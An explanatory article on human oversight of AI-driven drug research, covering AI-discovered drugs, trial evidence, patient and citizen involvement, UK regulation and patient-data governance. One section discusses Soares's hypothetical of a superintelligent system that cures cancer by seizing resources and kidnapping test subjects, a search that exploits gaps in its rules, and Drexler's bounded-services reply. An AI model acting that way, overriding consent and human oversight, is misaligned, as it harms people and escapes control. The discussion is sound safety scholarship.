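# Human oversight of AI-driven medical research: patients, doctors, citizens' groups, regulators and legislatures

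## What AI does in medical research and who can check it

AI-driven medical research is biomedical research in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work, whether that is proposing ideas, design, experiments or analysis. The best-documented cases come from drug discovery. By late 2026, several drugs developed with some help from AI had reached the large trials that come before approval. One of them, which counts as AI-developed only under a broad definition, was awaiting a decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States.

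Oversight means watching and questioning work done by others, and changing or stopping it where needed. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence for it. Medical research had plenty of both before AI arrived. For example, a company cannot freely test a new compound on sick people. Whether these arrangements still work when AI does much of the research is a practical question for patients and regulators. It is also disputed in the AI safety literature, where one side bases part of its argument on these arrangements.

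### From idea to treatment

A new drug usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that helps to drive a disease and that a drug might block. Developers then have to find a compound that blocks it, test the compound in cells, animals and then people, get a regulator's approval, and persuade doctors to prescribe it. Insilico Medicine, for example, used AI to find both the target and the compound for rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). IPF is a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause and no cure.

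Insilico used its own software, PandaOmics, to find the target. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, a review of AI in pharmacy, describes the search. The researchers trained models on biological data from patients with lung fibrosis and on text such as scientific reports and trial results. In one step they cut the data off at a set date and had the model predict targets from that point. They then kept only proteins that a small molecule could plausibly block and that were probably new enough to patent, so human commercial judgement shaped the list before any laboratory testing. The top candidate was TNIK, a protein that cancer researchers knew well but that nobody had tried to block as a treatment for fibrosis.

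A second program, the generative system Chemistry42, designed the compound by proposing new chemical structures instead of searching a catalogue of old ones. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that, once the shape of one region of TNIK was known, the system generated molecules able to form hydrogen bonds there, with a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket in the protein. Going from target to a compound fit for formal safety testing took about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years given in *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. The 18-month figure comes from the company's own account, so another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, advises caution about it.

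Laboratory and animal tests came next. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that the compound reduced scarring in several organs in animals, whether it was swallowed, inhaled or applied to the skin. AI systems can plan and run parts of such work, but the results still depend on how the tissue responds.

The same goes for trials in people, which a sponsor (the company or institution that starts a trial and is legally responsible for it) runs in three phases. According to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people to learn whether it is safe and at what dose, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and about 33% move on. Phase 3 tests the drug in 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25 to 30% get through.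 Insilico uses a third AI program, inClinico, to predict how its trials will turn out, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), but a prediction does not shorten the time a trial must follow its patients, which can be 52 weeks.

Multiplying those rates gives six or seven successes in Phase 3 for every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1. If AI designed molecules so safe that all of them passed Phase 1, and nothing else changed, the figure would rise to between eight and ten. Most drugs fail later, often because they do not help patients enough. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports a concern that, although AI drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase 1, the advantage might not last. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got past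 an early trial.

After the trials, the sponsor sends its evidence to a regulator, and if the regulator approves the treatment, doctors decide whom to treat. At the approval stage, AI matters mainly through the evidence it helped produce. In ordinary care, it may advise doctors or patients. This is a different job from research, but what happens to patients in ordinary care is also the last test of whether the research was right.

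### Where AI-designed drugs stand

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its list, on November 18, 2026. Rentosertib is one of the two candidates people mention most. It has the strongest claim among the leading candidates to being AI-discovered, but there is less evidence for it than for the other.

Its Phase 2a trial (an early, small Phase 2) enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. According to the company's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, 18 patients took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day and 17 took a placebo, all for 12 weeks. The trial assigned patients to these groups at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew who was in which group. It mainly tested safety, but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which falls as IPF advances.

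Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in those on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). These results are encouraging for a disease in which holding steady counts as success, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the groups is 118.7 mL, and a rough calculation that treats them as independent gives a 95% interval of about −11 to +248 mL, which includes no effect. The 98.4 mL figure is the change from the patients' own starting point, and the published intervals do not establish significance against placebo, although *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes it as a "statistically significant" gain versus placebo.

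Small groups are also sensitive to errors in a single patient's readings. Two patients, one on placebo and one on the lowest dose, had readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the official start of the trial, so their true starting values were uncertain. A 600 mL error in one person shifts the average of a 17-person group by about 35 mL. The researchers rightly reran the analysis without those two patients, but that could not make up for the small size of the groups.

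*New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the lead investigator's hospital in Beijing, lists diarrhoea and abnormal liver function as the most common safety problems, each in 14.8% of patients on the drug (8 of 54). All the problems cleared up when patients stopped taking it.

The Phase 3 trial should settle much of this. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had taken a dose. It plans to enrol 320 patients and compare the drug with placebo over 52 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* adds that the trial has 47 centres, all in China, and that the main measure is the yearly rate at which patients lose lung capacity. The registry's estimated date for the main results is October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects three to four years from the start of Phase 3 to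 approval if things go well.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease plaque psoriasis, is much further along. It blocks a protein called TYK2. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and sold it to Takeda. Takeda (2026) reports that in two Phase 3 trials, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, compared with 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an older pill. Serious adverse events occurred in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib and under 1% on placebo. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that in a direct comparison of about 600 patients, 36.5% of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% on its closest rival, deucravacitinib. The FDA has accepted the application for priority review and is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster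 hope in Q1* (2026). European regulators are also reviewing it.

There is no agreed definition of an AI drug. Trade journalists apply the label to zasocitinib, as in BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Nimbus, whose scientists used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target, is more reluctant. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". If AI has to find the target, rentosertib qualifies but zasocitinib doesn't. If AI only has to help choose or improve the molecule, both qualify, as does GB-0895, an asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines that is also in Phase 3. The definition doesn't affect how good the psoriasis results are, but it does change AI's track record in medicine. A report in the spring of 2027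 that the FDA has approved the first AI drug would be hard to assess without knowing which definition it uses.

### A machine that cures cancer

In all of these programmes, people chose the disease, recruited the patients and applied to the regulators. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) starts from a hypothetical case in which people do none of this. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, imagines a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human. Its task is to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people as test subjects.

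On this view, the problem is what the goal omits. Soares borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that if a goal mentions only *k* of the world's *n* features, a system that optimises hard will often push the others to extreme values if that helps even slightly with the *k*. The cancer goal omits, among other things, the consent of test subjects. Nor does it help if the system can work out what its makers meant, just as people know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

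Soares argues that a rule against kidnapping would not be enough, because the system would still search for whatever scores highest and would take the nearest route the rule failed to cover. He gives a real but modest example of such a search. Two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce a circuit that oscillates. On the physical hardware, the algorithm produced a makeshift radio, made from the circuit board's own tracks, that picked up signals from nearby machines. This is good evidence that a powerful search can find routes its designers never considered. It does not show that a medical system would kidnap anyone. That conclusion also assumes that one system has both the broad goal and the means to act on it.

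### Drexler's reply

K. Eric Drexler argues against that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that very capable AI can take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, and need not be a single agent with goals of its own. Section 28 applies this thesis to Soares's example. Drexler observes that even one new treatment draws on many separate skills, and he finds it hard to picture developers treating all of biomedical research as one task for one generic system to learn. The natural path is to automate the parts. No part then has "cure cancer" as its goal, and nobody has to define human welfare completely before starting.

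Drexler sets out the roles in biomedical research and its applications under four headings:

| Heading | Roles |
|---|---|
| Scientific research | Developing techniques; implementing experiments; modelling biological systems |
| Research direction | Resource allocation; project management; competitors and reviewers |
| Clinical practice | Patients; physicians; health service providers |
| Oversight | Citizens' groups; regulatory agencies; legislatures |

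The table lists patients and physicians under clinical practice, although they also do some checking, since a patient can refuse a treatment and a doctor can decline to prescribe it. Competitors and reviewers, listed under research direction, check things too. The table omits ethics committees, which must approve research on people before it begins. It sketches who is involved, and Drexler does not go on to examine what any of these bodies can do.

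He names three areas that call for strong human oversight: resource investments, experiments in living bodies, and clinical applications. He points out that law, regulation and institutional rules already require oversight in these areas, so it is "part of the task" and a system that avoided it would be doing the job badly. He adds that AI tools could make the overseers more effective. The three areas don't include choosing a target or designing a molecule on a computer, so an overseer sees a bad choice at that stage only when somebody asks for money to pursue it or wants to use the result in an animal or a person.

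Rentosertib fits Drexler's model rather well. Insilico used one program for the target, another for the molecule and a third for forecasting trials, and doctors at 22 sites treated the patients. But this shows only how one company built its tools. Drexler doesn't rule out a single system that could do the whole job, but he says there is little to gain from building one. A critic can answer that an agent which accepts a broad goal and needs hardly any supervision would be worth a great deal to its owner, whatever it did for medicine as a whole. Looking back four years later, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted the AI of the day quite well, but he also wrote that it anticipates a world where dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

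One half of the reply depends on the other, because ethics committees and regulators can do their work only if the division of research into bounded tasks holds. They deal with people who come to them or whom the law can reach, and Soares's system would not apply for their approval. If the division does hold, the remaining question is how good the institutions are. Drexler's observation that the law requires oversight does not answer that question, since people do many legally required things poorly.

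Elsewhere in the report, Drexler divides what humans do in research into participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation means acting inside the research process, where people may slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means observing the process, for instance its flows of information and resources, so that people can step in for safety. Drexler thinks guidance and monitoring need not slow the research, because they can happen outside the main loop of work, and developers who remove people from that loop can keep both.

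Drexler made the argument for basic AI research, meaning work on algorithms, training methods and the like, which need not affect the outside world directly. He expected many applications to need extensive human involvement and left them outside the argument. Medical research is an application in this sense. An ethics committee that must approve a trial before it begins is part of the process and delays it on purpose, and the patients who take the pills are literally participants. The three terms are still useful in medicine, but the promise of oversight without delay does not carry over.

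In his discussion of engineering design, Drexler adds a second limit. Effective human oversight "is not enough to avoid enormous problems", because systems that give people what they think they want can still do harm. He compares this to news that spreads whether or not it is true and food that stimulates appetite whether or not it is healthy. The medical equivalent would be a drug that does well on the measure everyone agreed to but badly on something nobody measured, and so would be approved even if every overseer did the job properly.

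### Four questions for any overseer

A body can be listed as an overseer without being able to catch mistakes. It helps to ask what each body can see, what it can stop, how fast it can act and whom it answers to.

Oversight depends first on what people can see. Someone who reads the plan for a rentosertib trial sees the compound, dose and schedule, but probably not the targets that the software ranked lower or the decision to prefer proteins that would lead to a patent. The power to stop research varies just as much. One body may be able to end a whole trial, another only to withdraw a single person from it, and a third only to object in public.

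Oversight has to be fast enough to prevent the harm it is meant to catch. The FDA's expedited review of zasocitinib will take about six months from acceptance to decision. That is reasonable for weighing a finished file on nearly 3,000 patients, but a patient whose liver tests turn bad in week three of a 12-week trial needs someone who can act that day.

The last question is to whom the overseers themselves are accountable. A safety team inside a drug company may see everything and be able to act within the hour, but it answers to managers who want the drug to succeed. A regulator answers to a legislature, which answers to voters. This form of accountability is slower and clumsier, but it does not depend on the company. Patients do not have to answer to anyone for leaving a trial.

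## Bringing patients and the public into decisions about research

A patient can leave a trial, but by then other people have chosen the disease, the compound and the measure of success. Patients and citizens who want a say in those choices have to get involved earlier. They can join research teams and funding panels, work through patient organisations, sit on citizens' juries, write to regulators, or protest, though almost none of these routes gives them a veto.

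### Patients on research teams and funding panels

A study is easiest to change before it starts. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) divides patient involvement into stages before, during and after development. At the first stage, patients can say which outcomes matter to them. In diabetes these include strokes, amputations, loss of sight and pain, yet in research the paper cites, only 18% of diabetes trials used an outcome of this kind as the main measure. Trials more often rely on substitutes that are quick to collect. AI increases the incentive to use substitutes, because a developer can train a model on plentiful cholesterol readings but would have to wait years for data on amputations. Drexler worried about systems that do well on the agreed measure and badly on something nobody measured. A patient who is present when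 the team chooses the measure is well placed to object if it leaves out something important.

During development, a team can consult an advisory group of people who have the condition or care for someone who does. The group can question how the researchers use data or interpret results while there is still time to change course. Khan and colleagues concede that all this takes researchers a lot of work and that a badly designed study wastes the patients' time as well.

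Patients on funding panels can help decide whether a project happens at all. In the US Department of Defense's breast cancer programme, patients and survivors have scored grant applications alongside scientists since the 1990s. But panels review only the proposals submitted to them, so they have no say when a company pays for its own search for drug targets.

There is less evidence that involving patients and the public improves research than supporters suggest. In a 2018 review in the *BMJ*, Joanna Crocker and colleagues pooled studies of recruitment and found that involvement raised the odds of a person joining a trial by a factor of 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). If 30% of the people invited would have joined anyway, about 33% would join with involvement. The effect was larger where the people involved had lived with the condition. This is useful for anyone running a trial,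 but it is much harder to measure whether patients lead researchers to ask better questions.

### Patient organisations and their money

A patient organisation can do things that a single patient on a committee cannot, such as keeping a register of people with a rare disease, helping a sponsor find volunteers and paying for research. The US Cystic Fibrosis Foundation put about $150 million into drug development at what became Vertex Pharmaceuticals, and the work led to ivacaftor, which the FDA approved in 2012. The foundation sold its rights to royalties in 2014 for $3.3 billion. A patient organisation can therefore change which diseases companies work on at the very first stage, but it can also end up with a financial interest in a drug whose price its members complain about.

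More often, money goes from companies to patient organisations. In a 2017 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Matthew McCoy and colleagues examined 104 of the largest US patient organisations. At least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39% had a current or former industry executive on the board. Companies may give to groups that already agree with them, so the funding doesn't prove that it changed any group's position. But a regulator who hears from such a group can't easily tell whether it would have taken the same position without the money.

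The usual response to industry funding of patient groups is disclosure, which is necessary but fairly weak, because the listener still has to guess how much to discount what a group says. Limiting the share of income a group can take from any one company would do more, as would public funding for the work of taking part. A ban on all industry funding would silence many small rare-disease groups, because the only company interested in the disease may also be the only donor.

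### Writing to a regulator

In the United States, an agency must generally publish a draft rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final version. Comments can change the wording of a rule, but they usually arrive after officials have decided what the rule is for. Agencies sometimes ask for information before they draft anything, and that is a better time to comment.

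Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI in general. They discarded 10,452 attachments shorter than two pages as unlikely to have much substance, and about 80% of those came from individuals. They also removed mass campaigns, because earlier research found that these have little measurable influence on final rules. That left 2,664 comments. The analysis therefore excluded most of what ordinary people wrote, and a busy official may well make a similar cut.

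Among the longer comments, businesses supplied less evidence for their length than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. A small patient group can therefore compete with a company on evidence, but its comment may still not change the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. A comment with data or a precise technical proposal seems to have a better chance, since former Environmental Protection Agency officials said in a survey of 115 that they valued both.

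### How a citizens' jury works

People who write to regulators already care about the issue, so a citizens' jury is a way to hear from people who don't. A small group, chosen by lot to reflect the population, hears evidence for several days and makes recommendations. A jury can advise at any stage, but it is most useful when a public body has yet to decide a question of values.

1. The commissioner, meaning the body that wants the advice, sets a question. It should be narrow enough to answer and still open. "Under what conditions, if any, should public money pay for trials of drugs that an AI system proposed?" would do. "How can we build trust in AI?" would not, because it assumes the answer.
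2. The organisers write to a large number of addresses picked at random. From the people who reply, they draw by lot a group of perhaps 12 to 24 that matches the population on age, sex, ethnicity, education and sometimes prior attitude to the subject. They pay the jurors, since otherwise people who can't afford a week off will stay away.
3. Witnesses from different sides present evidence and answer questions. A separate panel, with members who disagree with each other, checks the programme for balance beforehand.
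4. The jurors deliberate in small groups and together, with a facilitator and without the commissioner steering the discussion.
5. They write recommendations in their own words and vote on them, and the report gives the size and reasons of any minority.
6. The commissioner publishes a reply by a date it promised before the jury met, and gives reasons for anything it rejects.

The last step is the easiest for commissioners to skip. A jury has no power of its own, so a commissioner with no duty to reply can quote the recommendations it likes and ignore the rest.

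Choosing jurors by lot does not alone make a small jury representative. Suppose 4% of the population belongs to some group, such as people with a particular disability. Each random draw has a 96% chance of missing the group, so the chance that a jury of 24 has no member of it is 0.96 to the power 24, or 37.5%. The chance of exactly one member is also 37.5%, which leaves a 25% chance of two or more. A jury would need 74 people to bring the chance of missing the group below 5%.

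This is why organisers stratify, setting quotas and drawing by lot within them. Income is one characteristic worth a quota. In a Health Foundation survey of 8,000 people, reported in Digital Health's *Support for NHS tech and AI is not evenly distributed, finds study*, 55% of the public thought technology improved the quality of care, but only 40% did in households whose main earner was unemployed or in casual work. A quota can guarantee one juror with a learning disability, but that juror can't speak for everyone with a learning disability, perhaps least of all among 23 other jurors. It therefore makes sense to pair a jury, which weighs competing interests, with separate sessions run by patient groups, which supply experience the jurors lack.

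In 2019, a patient-safety research centre in Greater Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, held two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 people sitting for five days. They asked jurors to choose between more accurate AI systems and ones that could better explain their decisions. Two of the four scenarios were medical (diagnosing stroke and matching donated kidneys to patients), and the others were recruitment and criminal justice. Van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that jurors preferred accuracy in the medical scenarios but valued explanation as much as accuracy or more in the other two. The regulator drew on the juries for its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute.

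That was a real effect, and a slightly awkward one for professionals who assume that patients want every model explained. But the scenarios concerned care rather than research, and jurors might want more explanation when an AI system chooses which drug to test on them.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976

The best-known case of citizens deciding about research began in 1976, before Britain had modern citizens' juries, when Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work. In this work, scientists move genes from one organism into another. The laboratory would have the second-highest of four levels of containment, but some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Critics on Harvard's faculty, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, raised their objections outside the university, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took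 them up enthusiastically.

After two crowded hearings, the city council called in July for a three-month halt to work at the two highest levels of containment, and later extended it. The city manager appointed eight residents to a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a nurse who was also a nun, a former mayor who sold heating oil, a structural engineer and a doctor. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. Over the following months they spent about a hundred hours on the question, heard scientists from both sides and had them debate in a kind of mock trial.

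In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with more safeguards than the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, required. Laboratories would have to train staff, test the purity of their bacterial strains and monitor workers' health, and a new city committee would oversee them. The council made these recommendations law in February, about seven months after the halt began, and the law was the first of its kind in the US. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, moved to the city in 1982, and many others followed. People in Cambridge often credit the clear rules for this, although having Harvard and MIT nearby must have mattered more.

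The procedure had flaws. An official handpicked the members, and the board considered only health hazards, not wider ethical questions. But it met before the laboratory opened, the work at issue had stopped while it deliberated, and the council could turn its advice into law. Few later exercises have had all three advantages. Harvard's laboratory was also in a single place, under one council's authority. A city can't stop a drug-design program that runs in a data centre elsewhere, though it could still set conditions for the laboratory that makes the compound.

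### AIDS activists and drug trials

AIDS activists campaigned without the support of a council. In March 1987 the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV. In the main trial, 19 patients on placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. The same month, activists in New York founded ACT UP, a protest group that wanted faster access to experimental drugs and changes to clinical trials.

Its members objected to trials that gave dying people placebos, and to rules that kept participants from taking medicines against the infections that were killing them. Some participants had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were on the drug, shared pills or secretly took something else, which spoiled the comparison. The activists therefore argued that a trial patients could accept would also give more reliable results, and some of the statisticians who designed trials came to agree.

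In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 175 of them. Later that month the FDA issued rules, which it had already been working on, to speed up the development of drugs for life-threatening diseases. In 1989 the government accepted the "parallel track", an idea ACT UP had pressed for. It let people who couldn't join a trial of the drug ddI get it from their doctors while the trial continued. At another large protest, at NIH in May 1990, activists demanded a say in the design of trials. They soon had seats on the committees of the government's AIDS trials network, where they helped to widen the entry criteria and change the rules so that participants could take other medicines.

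Protest got the AIDS activists into meetings, but no one there listened until they had learned virology and statistics. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how becoming experts of a kind increasingly distanced them from other people with AIDS. The most prominent activists were mostly white, educated gay men. Women and drug users had to fight separately for places in trials.

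The activists also came to disagree about how quickly drugs should be approved. In 1992 the FDA began to approve drugs early based on substitute measures, such as the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The following year the European Concorde trial, with more than 1,700 participants, reported that giving AZT before symptoms appeared raised CD4 counts but did not help people live longer. Some activists concluded that they had pushed for access and neglected evidence. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to approve saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs, without a much larger trial. Other activists were furious. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995, and within two years combinations that included this class of drug had cut AIDS deaths sharply.

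That outcome supports the activists who wanted speed, but Concorde supports the others, and nobody could have known in advance which case saquinavir would resemble. People who will die within a year without a drug can reasonably accept risks that people with years to live would refuse, so a regulator who asks patients what they want will hear both views. One response, used in the parallel track, is to let the sickest patients take an unproven drug while a trial continues for everyone else. This works only if enough people still join the trial.

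### From public views to 44 recommendations in the UK

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, ran into the same conflict over AI. In September 2025 it set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules, mostly for AI products used in care, such as software that helps with diagnosis. The Commission did not deal with AI-designed drugs as such, but there is an unusually complete record of what people asked for and what they got.

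The MHRA published the first results in June 2026, in its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report*. An open call for evidence had drawn 761 responses, a third of them from patients and the public, according to the MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026). Of the patients and public who responded, 77% called the existing rules too loose or somewhat loose. Of industry respondents, 65% called them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Among health professionals, 52% called them too loose or somewhat loose, and 37% too restrictive or somewhat restrictive.

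The 77% comes from people who chose to respond, so it doesn't measure public opinion. The Commission's open question session doesn't measure it either. It was held online at 9.30 on a Wednesday morning, when many patients would be at work. The Commission had better evidence from workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, where the Health Foundation, a charity, and the polling company Ipsos brought together 78 people who broadly reflected the population. The participants put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. This fits what the 2019 juries had concluded about accuracy.

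National Voices, a coalition of health charities, ran separate workshops for 26 people from groups often left out of such exercises: young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities. It worked with organisations the participants already knew, adapted the sessions to their needs and paid them for their time. Participants wanted plain information, a person to talk to and the ability to opt out. They cared more about who would be held responsible for harm than about technical explanations.

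The Commission published its 44 recommendations on September 10. The table compares the public's main demands with the recommendations listed in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) and HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

| What people asked for | What the Commission recommended |
|---|---|
| Checks that continue after approval | Continuous monitoring throughout a product's life |
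| More scrutiny for riskier tools | Rules in proportion to risk, and stronger enforcement powers |
| Clear responsibility for harm | Contracts that divide duties between makers and providers; work on redress for patients |
| Knowing when AI is in use | An "expectation to be informed", and a public search for safety information |
| Consent, or a way to opt out | Neither account lists a right to either |
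| Accuracy and oversight before speed | Staged authorisation, with earlier use under close supervision |

The public had the most success where it agreed with the experts. Professionals and companies also favoured monitoring after approval, so the recommendations would probably have included it anyway. Consent is a better test of the public's influence because the groups disagreed about it.

The dispute was mainly about AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) presents a poll of 4,039 adults, intended to inform the Commission. Eight in ten wanted a right to consent, according to Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*. NHS guidance required services only to make patients aware of the scribe. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation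 highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that professionals asked the Commission for a "proportionate approach" to explaining AI. The outcome was much closer to the existing guidance than to what the poll's respondents wanted.

One argument for that result is that if AI is in dozens of hospital systems, a consent form for each would soon mean as little as a cookie banner. But a scribe is easy to switch off, and Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair and a GP, has said it is fine when her own patients decline. About 40% of UK GPs were already using scribes by then, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. A firm right to refuse would have disrupted a practice that doctors had adopted before anyone consulted the public.

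A common complaint is that consultation comes after the decision. The privacy group medConfidential objected to Foresight, a project that trained an AI model on NHS records, when the work was already under way. The Commission, which the MHRA announced under the title *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, came early enough to affect the rules but too late to ask whether the NHS should speed up its use of AI. Its members included experts from Microsoft and Google, according to Medical Device Network's *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS*. They served without pay, which is easier for people on a company salary than for most patients. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, said in the summer that its own members' priorities were "well represented" in the evidence.

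The MHRA can reply that a regulator doesn't decide how fast the NHS buys software, and that the public broadly supports its use. In *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found such support, conditional on strong safeguards. The Health Foundation published their full report on the same day as the recommendations. The Commission had seen an advance copy, but outsiders had only a short summary, so they could not point out a missing demand in time for it to be added.

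The government met its duty to reply promptly, responding in 26 days. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepts all 44 recommendations and sets out first steps for each, though accepting them does not by itself change the law. The law firm Burges Salmon expects a detailed plan by spring 2027 and yearly progress reports after that (*UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026). A board of regulators, health bodies, research organisations and the devolved administrations will oversee the work. The firm's list of members includes no patient organisation, although National Voices had asked for patients to have a voice at every stage, including once the technology is in use. A patient organisation on the board could notice if the "expectation to be informed" was being met only with a poster in the waiting room.

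Much about research itself is still undecided. The Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics review in England, told the Commission that the definition of when work with AI counts as research needed to be clearer (HRA, 2026). The MHRA has also opened a call for evidence on AI in medicines safety and development, which is much closer to the work that produced rentosertib. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) describes the call as seeking input from companies, researchers and "other stakeholders". That last group presumably includes patients, who this time could be heard before the rules exist.

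## Deciding which patient records an AI model may learn from

Unlike people who join a clinical trial, people whose medical records train an AI model usually don't know it, because the hospital, doctor's practice or health service that holds the records decides for them. The best-documented recent dispute over such a decision was in England, where researchers trained the Foresight model on the records of about 57 million people. NHS England, which runs the health service there, paused the project within weeks of its public announcement because family doctors objected.

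### From the purpose to the trained model

Whether an AI model may learn from a patient record depends first on why someone collected it. A general practitioner (GP), the British term for a family doctor, records a diagnosis to treat the patient. Data protection law in the UK and the EU generally lets researchers reuse such notes, with safeguards. But some datasets come with a promise of narrower use, and researchers need new permission to go beyond it.

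Someone must also have the legal power to release the records. The data controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for that use. GP practices in England are the data controllers for their patients' records, so NHS England needs either their agreement or a legal order to collect the records. Doctors also owe patients a duty of confidentiality, which a patient can waive by consenting and Parliament can set aside by statute.

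A project that needs consent can use a record only after the patient agrees, while one with an opt-out can use it unless the patient refuses. Requiring consent gives patients more control, but the people who volunteer are rarely typical of the population. UK Biobank, a large health study, recruited only about 5.5% of the people it invited, and those 500,000 volunteers were healthier than the general population.

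A data access committee should then review the project. Its members ask whether the research fits the purpose, whether the researchers need all the data they have requested, and whether the use would surprise patients. Ethics committees are a separate check, and many studies that use only data never go to a full committee. For national data in England, the data access committee is the Advisory Group for Data, a mix of independent members and NHS England staff. The group only advises, and a senior NHS England official decides. Minutes from the Advisory Group for Data (2025) show that on 5 June members discussed two requests that the official had already approved.

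Approved researchers should work inside a secure data environment, a computer system they can log in to but can't copy records from. Staff check any results before release. The alternative is to send researchers a copy and rely on a contract. In April 2026 UK Biobank data appeared for sale online after approved researchers had downloaded it, according to the House of Lords Library (2026).

Outsiders can check all this from a public register, provided that it lists each project by name, with the data and the reason.

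The last decision concerns the model itself, which older rules barely cover. A model can memorise parts of its training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from the web pages it had learned from. So the data controller has to decide whether a model trained on patient records may leave the secure environment, who will test it for memorised records, and what to do when a patient later objects. Removing a patient's data from a trained model usually means training it again. Regulators occasionally require more than retraining. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms it had built on data collected from children without their parents' consent.

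### Why removing names is not enough

In pseudonymised data, a code replaces each patient's name and health service number. The code lets researchers connect one person's hospital visits, prescriptions and diagnoses. It also lets anyone who recognises one event as a particular patient's read the rest of that patient's record.

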